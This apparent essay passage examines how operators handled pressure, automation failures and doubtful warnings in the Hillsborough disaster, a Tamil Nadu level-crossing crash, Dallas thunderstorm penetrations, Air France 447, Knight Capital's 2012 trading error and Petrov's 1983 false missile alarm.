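Conditions outside grew much worse in the quarter of an hour after Duckenfield's decision. The crowd lifted police horses off their feet, and people in it struggled to breathe. An inspector was handed a child so limp that he at first thought the boy was dead, but the boy recovered. The IOPC's *2.30pm–2.48pm* records that Superintendent Roger Marshall, who was in charge outside, was reluctant to open the exit gates because people would then enter without any control. But at 2.47 pm he radioed the police control box inside the stadium and asked for the gates to be opened. Nobody replied, and he tried again, warning that people could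 die.

The crowd physically pressed on Marshall, but it also gave him accurate information, because people near the turnstiles were in danger. An experienced commander might well have made the same choice. Brian Mole, who commanded the 1987 and 1988 semi-finals, told an earlier inquiry that he would have opened a gate to "preserve life", according to BBC News' *Former Hillsborough commander backed decision to open exit gate*. He added that there had been time to warn those inside.

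At 2.48 pm a steward opened Gate C, apparently to let out a supporter the police were ejecting, and between 130 and 180 people came in. Officers on foot and on horseback closed it again within about a minute. The opening seemed to ease the crush and had no obvious ill effect, and some of the officers nearby began to think of opening the gate again just as briefly. At 2.52 pm a steward opened it a second time. Mounted officers controlled the approach for a minute or so. Then one of the outer gates to the stadium burst open, followed by others, and the crowd ran through. More than 2,000 people entered by Gate C before anyone closed it.

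If that took about five minutes, they came in at roughly 400 a minute, while the seven turnstiles together could admit at most 88. Opening the gate did what the officers outside wanted, but it also removed the only limit on how quickly people reached the terraces. Most of the newcomers with standing tickets headed for a tunnel opposite the gate. The IOPC notes in *Re-examining the opening of the exit gates* that the word above the tunnel was "STANDING" and that the only sign to another route was hard to see. The tunnel led to Pens 3 and 4, in the centre of the terrace, and people entering it could not see how full those pens were. The side pens still had plenty of room.

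The turnstiles had never fully protected the centre pens, because they only limited how fast people came in. Supporters then chose their own pen, an arrangement the police called "find your own level". The inquests heard evidence that 678 people were in Pen 3 when the gate opened, which was about its safe capacity, according to BBC News' *Hillsborough terrace 'safe capacity' reached before more fans let in*. Up to 1,430 were in it later. Somebody therefore had to stop people from entering the tunnel, and this became urgent once the gate opened.

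### An order that nobody is known to have carried out

The IOPC now doubts that Gate C opened because of Duckenfield's order to "open the gates", as most people had assumed for decades. Operation Resolve compared camera footage, radio recordings and witness accounts, and found no officer who said he had acted on the order. None of the people directly involved in opening the gate has ever reported hearing the order, and the gate may already have been open when Duckenfield gave it.

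It remains unclear who authorised the opening. The two stewards at the gate gave inconsistent accounts. A police sergeant was leading a small group of supporters towards it, meaning to let them in under control, but said he was surprised when it opened. The inspector who had urged Marshall to act believed Marshall had given him permission, whereas Marshall insisted that they needed Duckenfield's agreement. In its findings on complaints and conduct matters, the IOPC refers to evidence that one officer asked for Gate C to be opened at 2.52 pm. Duckenfield had final authority on paper, but several people could open a gate without him, and he could not be sure that anyone had heard his decision.

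Duckenfield told no one to manage the supporters who were about to come in, and the officers at Gate C did not warn their colleagues inside. According to the IOPC, he later said that he had been busy watching events, that he had hoped officers who heard his order would use their initiative, and that he had expected supporters to pause on the concourse and recover. It had not occurred to him that they might use the tunnel. Officers who had worked on that concourse saw at once where the crowd would go. One sergeant said that with some warning he could have considered having the tunnel closed, and Hopkins thought two or three officers would have been enough to close it. At the inquests Duckenfield accepted that his failure to close the tunnel "was the direct cause" of the deaths, as Reuters reported in *Hillsborough police chief admits his mistake caused 96 deaths*.

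The information the police needed was split between groups who did not share it. Officers outside knew about the crush at the turnstiles but not about the full centre pens. Those beside the pitch could see the pens but did not know what was happening outside. Only those in the control box could see both areas, through its windows and on its screens, and nobody there passed on the full information. The orders for the day did not assign any officer to check how full the pens were. Duckenfield believed that this was the responsibility of the club's stewards, as national guidance recommended, but the club had instructed them to leave crowd control to the police.

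Gate A shows that a safer opening was possible. Officers there faced the same crush and feared that the gate would burst. By 2.55 pm they had formed a cordon on the inside, and only then asked for permission to open it. They let people in for about a minute and a half, steered them away to the North Stand and closed the gate safely. The comparison is not perfect, because Gate A was closest to the turnstiles for a seated stand and the opening of Gate C had already relieved some of the pressure. But before the officers at Gate A set aside the same rule, they replaced the control it had provided.

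### Early accounts that blamed the public

By 3.15 pm Duckenfield had led officials of the Football Association to believe that Liverpool supporters had forced the gate open. Ten minutes later a television commentator was telling viewers that people without tickets had broken in. The IOPC considers Duckenfield the most likely source of the story, at least indirectly. The chief constable told journalists that evening that the police had asked for a gate to be opened, but some newspapers still blamed the supporters the next day. Duckenfield admitted at the inquests in 2015 that he had lied. (A jury acquitted him of manslaughter in 2019.)

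In 2016 the inquest jury found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. In *New Hillsborough report* (2025), the IOPC again found no evidence that supporters' behaviour had caused or contributed to the disaster. It also identified 327 officers' statements that had been amended, over 100 more than earlier investigators had found. The police's inadequate planning had created the pressure they faced from the crowd.

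A railway accident in India gives another reason to be cautious about claims that a member of the public pressured an operator. On 8 July 2025 a train struck a school van at a level crossing in the Cuddalore district of Tamil Nadu, killing three students. The railway's first account was believable: the gatekeeper had been about to close the gate when the van's driver insisted on crossing. But inquiries later found that the gatekeeper had never closed the gate.

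Such a story can suit everyone on the operator's side because it gives the operator an excuse and shifts part of the blame to someone outside the organisation, who may be dead or injured. Investigators therefore need evidence that the pressure existed, such as recordings or independent witnesses, before they treat it as a cause.

The crossing had no interlock between the gate and the railway signals, so station staff had to rely on the gatekeeper's word that the road was closed. An interlock keeps the signal at red until the gate is down and locked, and once the signal has cleared for a train, it holds the gate down until the train has passed. If the gatekeeper forgets to close the gate, the train's driver gets a red signal. If a motorist begs or threatens him while a train is coming, he cannot raise the gate. An interlock would therefore have protected the van under either version of events,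 provided that the train's driver obeyed the signal.

The same idea needs more care in a football ground. A lock that kept Gate C shut while the centre pens were full would have trapped people in the crush outside. It would have been better to let the gate open only after someone had closed the tunnel. The officers at Gate A did something similar by hand when they formed their cordon first. When an operator is under pressure, an interlock protects only against the danger its designers had in mind, and if they chose the wrong condition, it can block the action that would save lives.

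### Pilots who followed other pilots into storms

A pilot's choice may persuade the pilot behind, even though one aircraft puts no physical pressure on the next. In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) studied arrivals at the two main airports in Dallas. They worked at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and wanted to help air traffic planners predict when pilots would refuse a route.

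The study used 63 hours of weather and flight data from nine stormy days in the spring and summer of 1997. About 4,300 aircraft arrived in that time, and 1,279 of them had a total of 1,952 encounters with storm cells. An analyst watched animated radar images and judged which aircraft had turned to avoid a storm. Pilots flew into the storm in 1,310 encounters, about two-thirds of the total.

Many of those storms were weak. Controllers measured rain on a scale of six levels and expected pilots to avoid anything at level 3 or above. Pilots flew into 423 of the 908 storms at those levels, or 47 percent. They entered 90 percent of the ones within 25 km of the airport and 26 percent of the ones farther out.

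Rhoda and Pawlak then compared flights in different circumstances. The first two rows below cover only heavy storms, and the last two cover storms of every strength.

| Circumstance | Share that flew into the storm | Share in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Another aircraft had used the route in the past ten minutes | 56% (344 of 610) | 26% (79 of 298) |
| Flight more than 15 minutes late | 51% (39 of 77) | 15% (79 of 531) |
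| After dark, storm without lightning | 89% | 73% by day |
| After dark, storm with strong lightning | 69% | 40% by day |

Part of the difference between followers and leaders arises because followers were more often close to the airport, where nearly every pilot flew into the storms. Excluding encounters within 25 km of the airport, about 34 percent of followers and 23 percent of leaders flew in, which reduces the gap from 30 percentage points to 11. These figures are approximate because the counts for leaders and followers near the airport do not match the count for all aircraft there.

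The printed figure of 15 percent for flights that were not late cannot be right. Rhoda and Pawlak lacked schedules for some aircraft, and if their numbers were correct, those aircraft would have flown into heavy storms 305 times in only 300 encounters. Their comparison beyond 25 km is more believable, at 39 percent for late flights and 18 percent for the rest. It fits the idea of production pressure, but it includes only 36 encounters by late aircraft.

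The researchers were surprised that pilots did not avoid more storms at night, when lightning is easier to see. One possible explanation is that pilots can see the shape of the clouds by day, while at night the flashes light up neighbouring clouds and make it hard to tell which one is dangerous. Only four of the nine days included any flying after dark, and just 42 of the night encounters involved strong lightning.

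### Was the aircraft ahead good evidence?

A pilot who follows another aircraft through a storm may be reasoning well. Near an airport, all the pilots waiting to land share one radio frequency, so they hear those ahead report a rough ride or an abandoned landing. Rhoda and Pawlak cite earlier studies in which pilots took such reports into account. A pilot who hears that the ride was smooth learns something about the air itself, which is more useful than knowing only that someone else chose to enter it. Rhoda and Pawlak did not collect the radio conversations, so they could not tell whether the followers were relying on these reports or only on the fact that others had gone ahead.

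The weather may also explain part of the difference. A leader was an aircraft on a route that nobody had used for at least ten minutes. Some routes may have been empty for that long because a storm had already driven the traffic elsewhere, so leaders may have met worse weather on average than followers. The comparison was limited to heavy storms, but storms at levels 3 and 5 both counted as heavy.

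In *The Thunderstorm Penetration/Deviation Decision in the Terminal Area*, Rhoda and Pawlak suggested that flying into storms near the airport was "quite possibly a rational choice", since a detour there lengthened the flight considerably, while one farther out added very little. They still found the behaviour disturbing, because an aircraft about to land has little speed or height to spare if the wind suddenly changes.

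The evidence from the aircraft ahead is also weakest here. Their smooth rides suggest that the next ride will be smooth, but they do little to rule out a rare disaster. Suppose a pilot thinks a storm is equally likely to be harmless or to be of a kind that brings down one aircraft in a hundred. If ten aircraft then pass through safely, the chance that the storm is the dangerous kind falls only from 50 percent to about 47, because ten safe passages are very likely in either case.

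Storms also change within minutes. On 2 August 1985 a small jet flew through a thunderstorm on its approach to Dallas/Fort Worth and landed safely. Delta Air Lines Flight 191, next in line, met a violent downdraught in the same storm and crashed, killing more than 130 people.

### How copying can outweigh what people see

Followers can all go wrong even if each reasons correctly. In an informational cascade, each person copies those before him and disregards his own observations. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this in 1992, and a simple version of it applies to a line of aircraft.

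Suppose a storm is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each pilot's radar gives the right answer two times in three. Each pilot can see what the pilots ahead did but not what their radars showed. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a pilot trusts his own radar.

The first pilot's radar indicates that the storm is safe, so he flies in. The second pilot's radar indicates the same, and he follows. The third pilot's radar indicates danger. He can infer from the first two pilots' choices that both their radars indicated safety. Each of those readings doubles the odds that the storm is safe, which gives 4 to 1, and his own reading halves them to 2 to 1. The storm is still more likely to be safe than dangerous, so he flies in despite his own radar.

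The fourth pilot sees three aircraft ahead of him, but the third pilot would have gone in whatever his radar showed, so the third pilot's choice adds no information. The fourth pilot is therefore in the same position as the third and also goes in. Even the hundredth pilot, who sees that 99 aircraft have gone in, is relying on just two radar readings.

If the storm is dangerous, the first two pilots both misread it with a probability of one in nine, and both read it correctly with a probability of four in nine. Otherwise they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the next two pilots start afresh. Later pilots therefore end up copying the wrong choice one time in five. Each pilot would be wrong more often, one time in three, if he relied only on his own radar, but a hundred pilots who pooled their readings would almost never be wrong.

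The example treats needless detours and flights into danger as equally bad. Real pilots would want much better odds than 2 to 1 before entering a storm, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism, not the actual risk.

The Dallas data do not show a full cascade. More than 25 km from the airport, about two-thirds of followers turned aside from heavy storms, so most were still using their own judgement. Near the airport the pattern looks more like copying, as 211 of 220 followers flew into heavy storms, compared with 22 of 51 leaders. But pilots close to landing also had less room to turn and heard more from the pilots ahead, and either could produce the same pattern.

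### A second test in Chicago

In *Prediction of Terminal-area Weather Penetration based on Operational Factors*, Lin and Balakrishnan (2013) examined arrivals at Chicago O'Hare on eight stormy days in 2008 to see whether facts about a flight, such as its delay or its place in a line of traffic, could help predict whether it would enter severe weather within 200 km of the airport. Their model combined 500 decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. They scrambled one factor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

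Weather within 50 km of the airport had the highest score, at 22.7. The number of aircraft that had taken the same path in the previous half hour scored 10.6, and a flight was more likely to enter severe weather when many aircraft had done so. Delay in the air scored only 5.5, which gives little support to the large effect of lateness in Dallas. Lin and Balakrishnan concluded that such factors were secondary to the weather. They thought the result for preceding aircraft supported the idea that pilots tend to follow established paths, "perhaps through worsening weather".

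In the same study, the number of aircraft that took the same path in the next half hour scored 6.7, although a pilot can hardly be copying aircraft that are still behind him. Busy paths presumably have something else in common, such as a lack of alternatives or controllers who keep sending traffic along them, and this probably explains some of the score for preceding aircraft too.

The model was also much better at identifying flights that would avoid severe weather than flights that would enter it. Only about 66 of some 4,400 flights in a typical test did so. At its middle setting, the model correctly flagged 51 of these and wrongly flagged about 556 others. Together, the two studies support a modest effect of the aircraft ahead, but neither can show whether pilots were copying it, acting on good information or following traffic control.

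On 2 July 2008, one of the days in Chicago, a line of storms approached O'Hare and more than twenty aircraft flew through severe weather near the airport. Traffic managers then imposed a ground stop, which keeps aircraft bound for an airport from taking off. Lin and Balakrishnan believe the number of aircraft entering the storms was part of the reason. The managers could see the whole line of traffic at once, and they could act without waiting for a pilot to turn away first.

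## Air France 447 and Knight Capital: corrections that made things worse

In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost reliable speed readings for about a minute and flew a working airliner into a stall. All 228 people on board died. In 2012 staff at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, spread a fault in their trading system to more computers while trying to repair it. In both cases people soon knew something was wrong, but they misjudged the problem and their corrections made it worse.

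The emergency on Flight 447 began with a handover, when the automation returned control to the pilots. At Knight there was no handover, and the system kept trading while the staff looked for the cause.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. At about 02:00 UTC, with the autopilot flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The flying pilot, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had about 2,900 hours of experience. The monitoring pilot was 37 and had more than twice as much.

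An airliner measures its speed with forward-facing pitot tubes, which sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked Flight 447's tubes near the top of a layer of storm cloud. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, followed by the automatic thrust control. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. The French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the rest of the flight. The timeline below comes from its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

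| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The flying pilot says "I have the controls" and starts to pull the nose up |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 0:11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | The left-hand display shows a correct speed again, 223 knots |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling up |
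| About 1:00 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots; the aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet, at around this time |
| 1:37 | The captain returns; seconds later the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:12 | The flying pilot lowers the nose and the stall warning returns |
| 4:12 | An automatic voice warns that the ground is close |
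| 4:23 | The recordings end |

The original fault soon cleared on its own. The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. The engines and control surfaces responded to the pilots' commands throughout.

### How pulling up stalled the aircraft

A wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Raising the nose increases this angle and, up to a point, the lift. Beyond that point the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing, so lift falls and drag rises sharply. This is a stall, and pilots usually recover from it by lowering the nose and accepting a loss of height.

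According to the BEA, the A330's normal angle of attack at cruising height and speed is about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning. The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees above the horizon within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, and the climb had slowed it by about 50 knots after half a minute.

The automatic thrust control had been slowing the aircraft slightly when it disconnected, which left the engines turning at 84 percent of their reference speed when level flight needed 95 percent. The flying pilot later selected full thrust but kept the nose up, and by then the drag was too great for the aircraft to accelerate.

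Once the aircraft began to fall, the air met the wings from below, so the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees even though the nose still pointed about 15 degrees above the horizon. At the end, the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, nearly the same as its forward speed of 107 knots over the sea.

The A330's flight computers normally prevent this by keeping the angle of attack below the stall, even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers rejected the speed measurements, they switched to a reduced mode called alternate law, which had a stall warning but no such protection. In most older aircraft, a pilot has to pull back further to hold height as the speed falls, and can feel the stall approaching. The A330 does not need that extra pull in alternate law, and the BEA thought this could have helped to hide the danger from the flying pilot.

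### A warning that stopped while the stall continued

The stall warning relies on sensors that measure the angle of attack, and these need enough air flowing past them. To prevent false warnings, the computers reject the sensors' readings when the measured speeds are below 60 knots. Without a valid reading, the warning cannot sound.

Flight 447 fell at such a steep angle that too little air entered the forward-facing pitot tubes, and the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed the computers rejected the sensor readings used for the stall warning, so the warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was stalled more deeply than before. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the computers accepted the readings again and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. A pilot who did not know this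 rule could think that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended it. The operators at Three Mile Island had received similar false encouragement when the water level kept rising after they cut the cooling.

This reversal cannot explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded for almost a minute. The BEA thought recovery was probably out of reach by the time the warning became intermittent. But the same rule may have done some harm earlier. The first warning, five seconds after the autopilot disconnected, should have lasted several seconds, but very low speed readings from the blocked tubes cut it short. The monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?" He may have meant the warning, and if so he had heard only a fragment of it.

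### Why nobody kept the nose down

Startle is the most obvious explanation for the first pull on the stick. The pilot flying was in the dark and already uneasy about the weather ahead when an alarm interrupted a quiet cruise. The blocked tubes also made his display show a sudden loss of about 300 feet, and he may have tried to regain the height. The BEA regarded surprise as a normal reaction that any crew might have had. It found the first pull fairly easy to understand but could not say why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in stopping the aircraft from rolling, or he may still have wanted to climb out of the cloud, as he had before the alarm.

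Lack of practice explains more of what followed. The flying pilot had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings. Airline pilots almost never flew by hand at cruising altitude, and neither copilot had been trained to do so in flight. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Bainbridge's argument that manual skill fades without use therefore only partly fits, because these pilots had had little chance to learn to fly by hand at cruising altitude.

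The crew had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, which was to switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and thrust. This would keep the aircraft safe while they looked for the fault. Neither copilot called for the procedure, although both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months. The simulator exercise did not include the many messages that appeared on the real flight.

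The pilots may also have heard the stall warning and disbelieved it. The BEA compared 17 earlier events in which crews lost their speed readings in similar conditions. Those crews noticed the stall warning, but many thought it inconsistent with the rest of what they saw, and they rarely used the procedure. The pilot flying Flight 447 may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The aircraft was shaking, which pilots learned in theoretical training to associate with both excessive speed and a stall, although an A330 shakes this way only when approaching a stall. He may also have shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall, which was true only while its normal protection was working.

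The cockpit displays and alerts gave the pilots little help in correcting such a mistake. The pilots received no message that the speed readings were unreliable. They saw only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. One message included a maximum speed but no minimum, and no display showed the angle of attack. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Studies that the BEA cites suggest that people with a heavy workload can miss a rare audible warning, especially when it conflicts with what they see.

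The flight director may have encouraged the flying pilot to pull up. It displays crossbars that a pilot can follow to stay on a chosen path. The bars had vanished with the speed readings but came back on their own, set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. A pilot could have taken their return as a sign that they were reliable again. The procedure for unreliable speeds would have required the crew to switch the flight director off.

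The monitoring pilot nearly corrected the error. He noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to go down. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb, and the monitoring pilot went back to searching for the fault. He could not easily see how far his colleague was moving the stick. Shortly before the captain returned, the monitoring pilot took control, but the flying pilot took it back almost at once. Neither announced what he was doing.

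The 17 earlier events are the best evidence for weighing these explanations. Those crews had much the same instruments, and they also distrusted the warning and failed to use the procedure, but none of them departed seriously from their flight path. Disbelief and poor cues were therefore not enough to cause a crash. Flight 447 differed in its sustained climb, and nobody has established why the flying pilot kept it up. The earlier crews' good fortune also misled Air France, Airbus and the regulators, who took it as a sign that the procedure was dealing with the risk when crews were hardly using it.

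### The French courts and the causal chain

By law, the BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame. In the criminal case, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Air France was charged with not training its pilots for iced-up pitot tubes, and Airbus with being too slow to warn airlines about the tubes. Both companies knew of the problem and had decided to replace this model of tube. Air France received its first modified aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 left Rio.

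A Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. It found that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Khaleej Times, *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash*, 2026). Both said they would appeal.

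The two courts differed mainly on how to treat the pilots' errors. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted, as quoted in The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. Her court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The BEA's findings support the idea of a causal chain, linking the crew's confusion to training, displays and years of missed warnings. But other crews with similar training and equipment kept their aircraft under control, so the findings do not support "solely" as a technical explanation.

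### What experiments show about taking over

One accident cannot show whether automation generally makes people worse at taking over. Researchers can test this by giving people a task with different amounts of automatic help and then making the automation fail. In 2014, human factors researchers pooled 18 such experiments on tasks including process control and air traffic control.

They divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a cockpit, for example, a radar gathers weather information and a computer could analyse it by marking dangerous storms. Another system could choose a turn to avoid them, and an autopilot could fly it. A system was more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

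The original experiments seldom reported effect sizes in a comparable form, so the researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by how automated they were and by how well people performed with them. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means it got worse each time.

More automation generally helped while it worked, with an average score of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine experiments, five of which found that people did worse after more automation. More automation also tended to reduce people's awareness of what the system was doing, with an average of −0.29 across 11 experiments, although two of them found the opposite.

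The trade-off seemed strongest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a breakdown. This is probably because people who choose each action themselves have to keep track of the situation. The researchers therefore advised designers to keep people involved in decisions wherever a failed handover would be serious.

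The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and few of the tasks resembled a full day's work. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of studies reasonable but doubt that data of this kind can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on cars as also mixed, with some studies reporting poorly balanced mental workload and others about the same workload as in manual driving.

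The experiments fit Flight 447 in one respect. Its autopilot had been choosing and making every small correction, so the copilots took over without a recent feel for how the aircraft was responding. But the pilots also had to work out that the automation had failed and what they had to do, which most laboratory participants already know.

### Knight Capital: one server without the new code

Knight Capital handled share orders for other firms' customers. Its automated router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old function in SMARS used a counter to determine when to stop sending child orders. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and never retested the old function. The mistake was harmless as long as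 nobody used the function, but Knight left the function on its servers.

In the summer of 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. Orders for the programme carried a marker that Knight had once used to switch on the old function. The updated servers handled these orders correctly. On the server without the new code, the marker still switched on the old function, which no longer registered that an order was complete.

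The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records that on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's order router, SMARS, sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. This resulted in more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff dozens of automated e-mails warning of an error in the router. Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. On Flight 447, by contrast, the warning sounded in the cockpit.

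Once trading began, the staff could tell that something was wrong but not what. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly. They had some reason to suspect the new code, since the trouble had started on the first day of the new programme. But those servers still contained the old function. Without the new code, the marker triggered the old function there too, and the fault spread from one server to the rest.

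Knight ended up with "several billion dollars" in unwanted holdings, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

### What a limit or a stop switch would have done

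Since 2011, SEC Rule 15c3-5 had required Knight and other brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls against erroneous orders and orders that exceeded preset credit and capital limits. The SEC (2013) found Knight's safeguards inadequate in its first case under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, interprets the order to mean that firms need controls to halt a system when it malfunctions.

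An automatic limit could have stopped the router before anyone understood the fault. If Knight's unwanted holdings grew steadily to $3 billion, a cautious reading of "several billion", they grew by about $67 million a minute, and a $50 million limit on holdings would have stopped the router within the first minute. A limit on losses might have acted later, because a firm cannot know its full loss until it has sold what it bought by mistake.

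The limit is hard to set because one that is too low will interrupt legitimate business on busy days, and staff will be tempted to raise it or switch it off. A simpler check would have avoided much of this problem by comparing the shares traded for each customer with the shares that customer had ordered. The shares traded should never exceed the shares ordered, so the check could be strict without causing many false alarms. SMARS traded 397 million shares for 212 small orders, an average of almost 1.9 million each.

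Someone has to decide to use a stop switch, but they do not have to know what caused the problem. If Knight's staff had stopped the router after five minutes, they would have avoided about eight-ninths of the loss, assuming it built up evenly. They would still have had to sell the shares Knight had already bought. For the switch to be useful, somebody must have tested that it stops every server, and the staff on duty must know that they may use it without asking a manager. The shutdown button at Chernobyl is the extreme example of a stop switch that nobody had properly tested in the conditions where it mattered.

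The pilots of Flight 447 had full authority over their aircraft but did not understand what it was doing. Knight's staff did not understand their system either, and they had no tested way to stop it. The lack of a way to stop it was the more serious problem for Knight, because a broker that stops sending orders loses business but is otherwise safe, whereas pilots cannot simply switch off an aircraft in flight.

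The closest the pilots could come to stopping was to hold a normal nose angle and thrust until the speed readings returned. In alternate law, the A330 stays close to level flight with little pilot input, so they would mainly have needed to add some thrust and make small corrections to keep the wings level. The procedure for unreliable speeds included this kind of holding action, but the crew had to recognise that the speeds were unreliable and judge that the flight was in danger before they would use it from memory. A safe first response therefore depended on a diagnosis. The emergency procedures that American nuclear plants adopted after Three Mile Island avoid this dependence by starting from symptoms.

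Automatic limits can fail too if they depend on the same information as the system they protect. The A330's stall protection was such a limit, and it was lost along with the speed readings. At Knight, the counter that should have ended each order was part of the program that sent the orders, and a change to that program disabled it. A separate check on the number of shares traded would have kept working.

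## Petrov and the Patriot batteries: false warnings disbelieved and believed

The pilots of Flight 447 may have disbelieved a true stall warning. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and act on a false one. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov avoided this mistake in September 1983, when a computer warned him that American nuclear missiles were on their way and he judged the warning false. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of Patriot air defence batteries accepted false warnings of missile attack, and their batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

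Petrov turned out to be right and the Patriot crews wrong, but none of them could be sure at the time. The right response to a doubtful warning depends on how likely the danger was to begin with, whether the operator can check the warning before he has to act, and which mistake would be worse.

### Five launches from one satellite

Soviet early-warning radars could detect missiles only after they had risen above the horizon, which left the country's leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond. The Soviet Union added satellites to extend this to about half an hour (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellites watched for the hot exhaust of missiles leaving American bases, and a computer analysed their signals. The military did not formally accept the system until December 1982.

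Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in charge of the satellites' command centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen displayed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Within minutes the system reported four more launches and the alert changed to "missile strike", as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). His crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong.

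The probable cause was sunlight. Forden and his co-authors worked out that the satellite on watch, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line when the alarm began. High clouds over the field could then have reflected enough infrared light to look like a missile's exhaust. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep reflected sunlight out of the sensors, but that night the angle made the reflection stronger. This explanation is an informed guess, though it fits a Soviet commission's finding that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

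If the explanation is right, the later alerts added almost no evidence to the first, because all five came from one satellite facing the same sun, and each new patch of bright cloud could produce another. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a second satellite over the Atlantic, so that it could always see the missile fields from two very different angles, at least one of them free of reflections.

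### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Petrov gave several reasons for his decision over the years. The best known is that the system reported too few missiles. He expected a real attack to be massive, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he said in a press article held by the National Security Archive. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension of that autumn, and he knew the satellite system was new and had given false alarms before.

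Petrov also distrusted the alert because it looked too good. A detected launch had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he told the BBC that he doubted a real signal could have passed them all under those conditions.

Petrov also looked for confirmation elsewhere and found none. Operators could see the picture from the satellite's sensors as well as the computer's assessment, and *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the picture showed no launch. Petrov recalled that a separate group, whom the BBC calls satellite radar operators, had registered no missiles either, but his instructions treated that group as a support service and required him to rely on the computer. Physics Today adds that the more reliable ground radars also showed nothing.

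At first, the lack of radar detections was only weak evidence that the warning was false. If the satellites gave half an hour's warning and the ground radars a quarter of an hour, the radars would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real missile's flight. The empty satellite picture was better evidence, because a real launch should have appeared on it at once.

Petrov told army headquarters that the warning was a false alarm, and then he had to wait. After 23 minutes nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. Thirty years later he said he had thought the odds of the alarm being real were 50-50. He received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, and he believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for a system that had entered service too early.

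### How much depended on him

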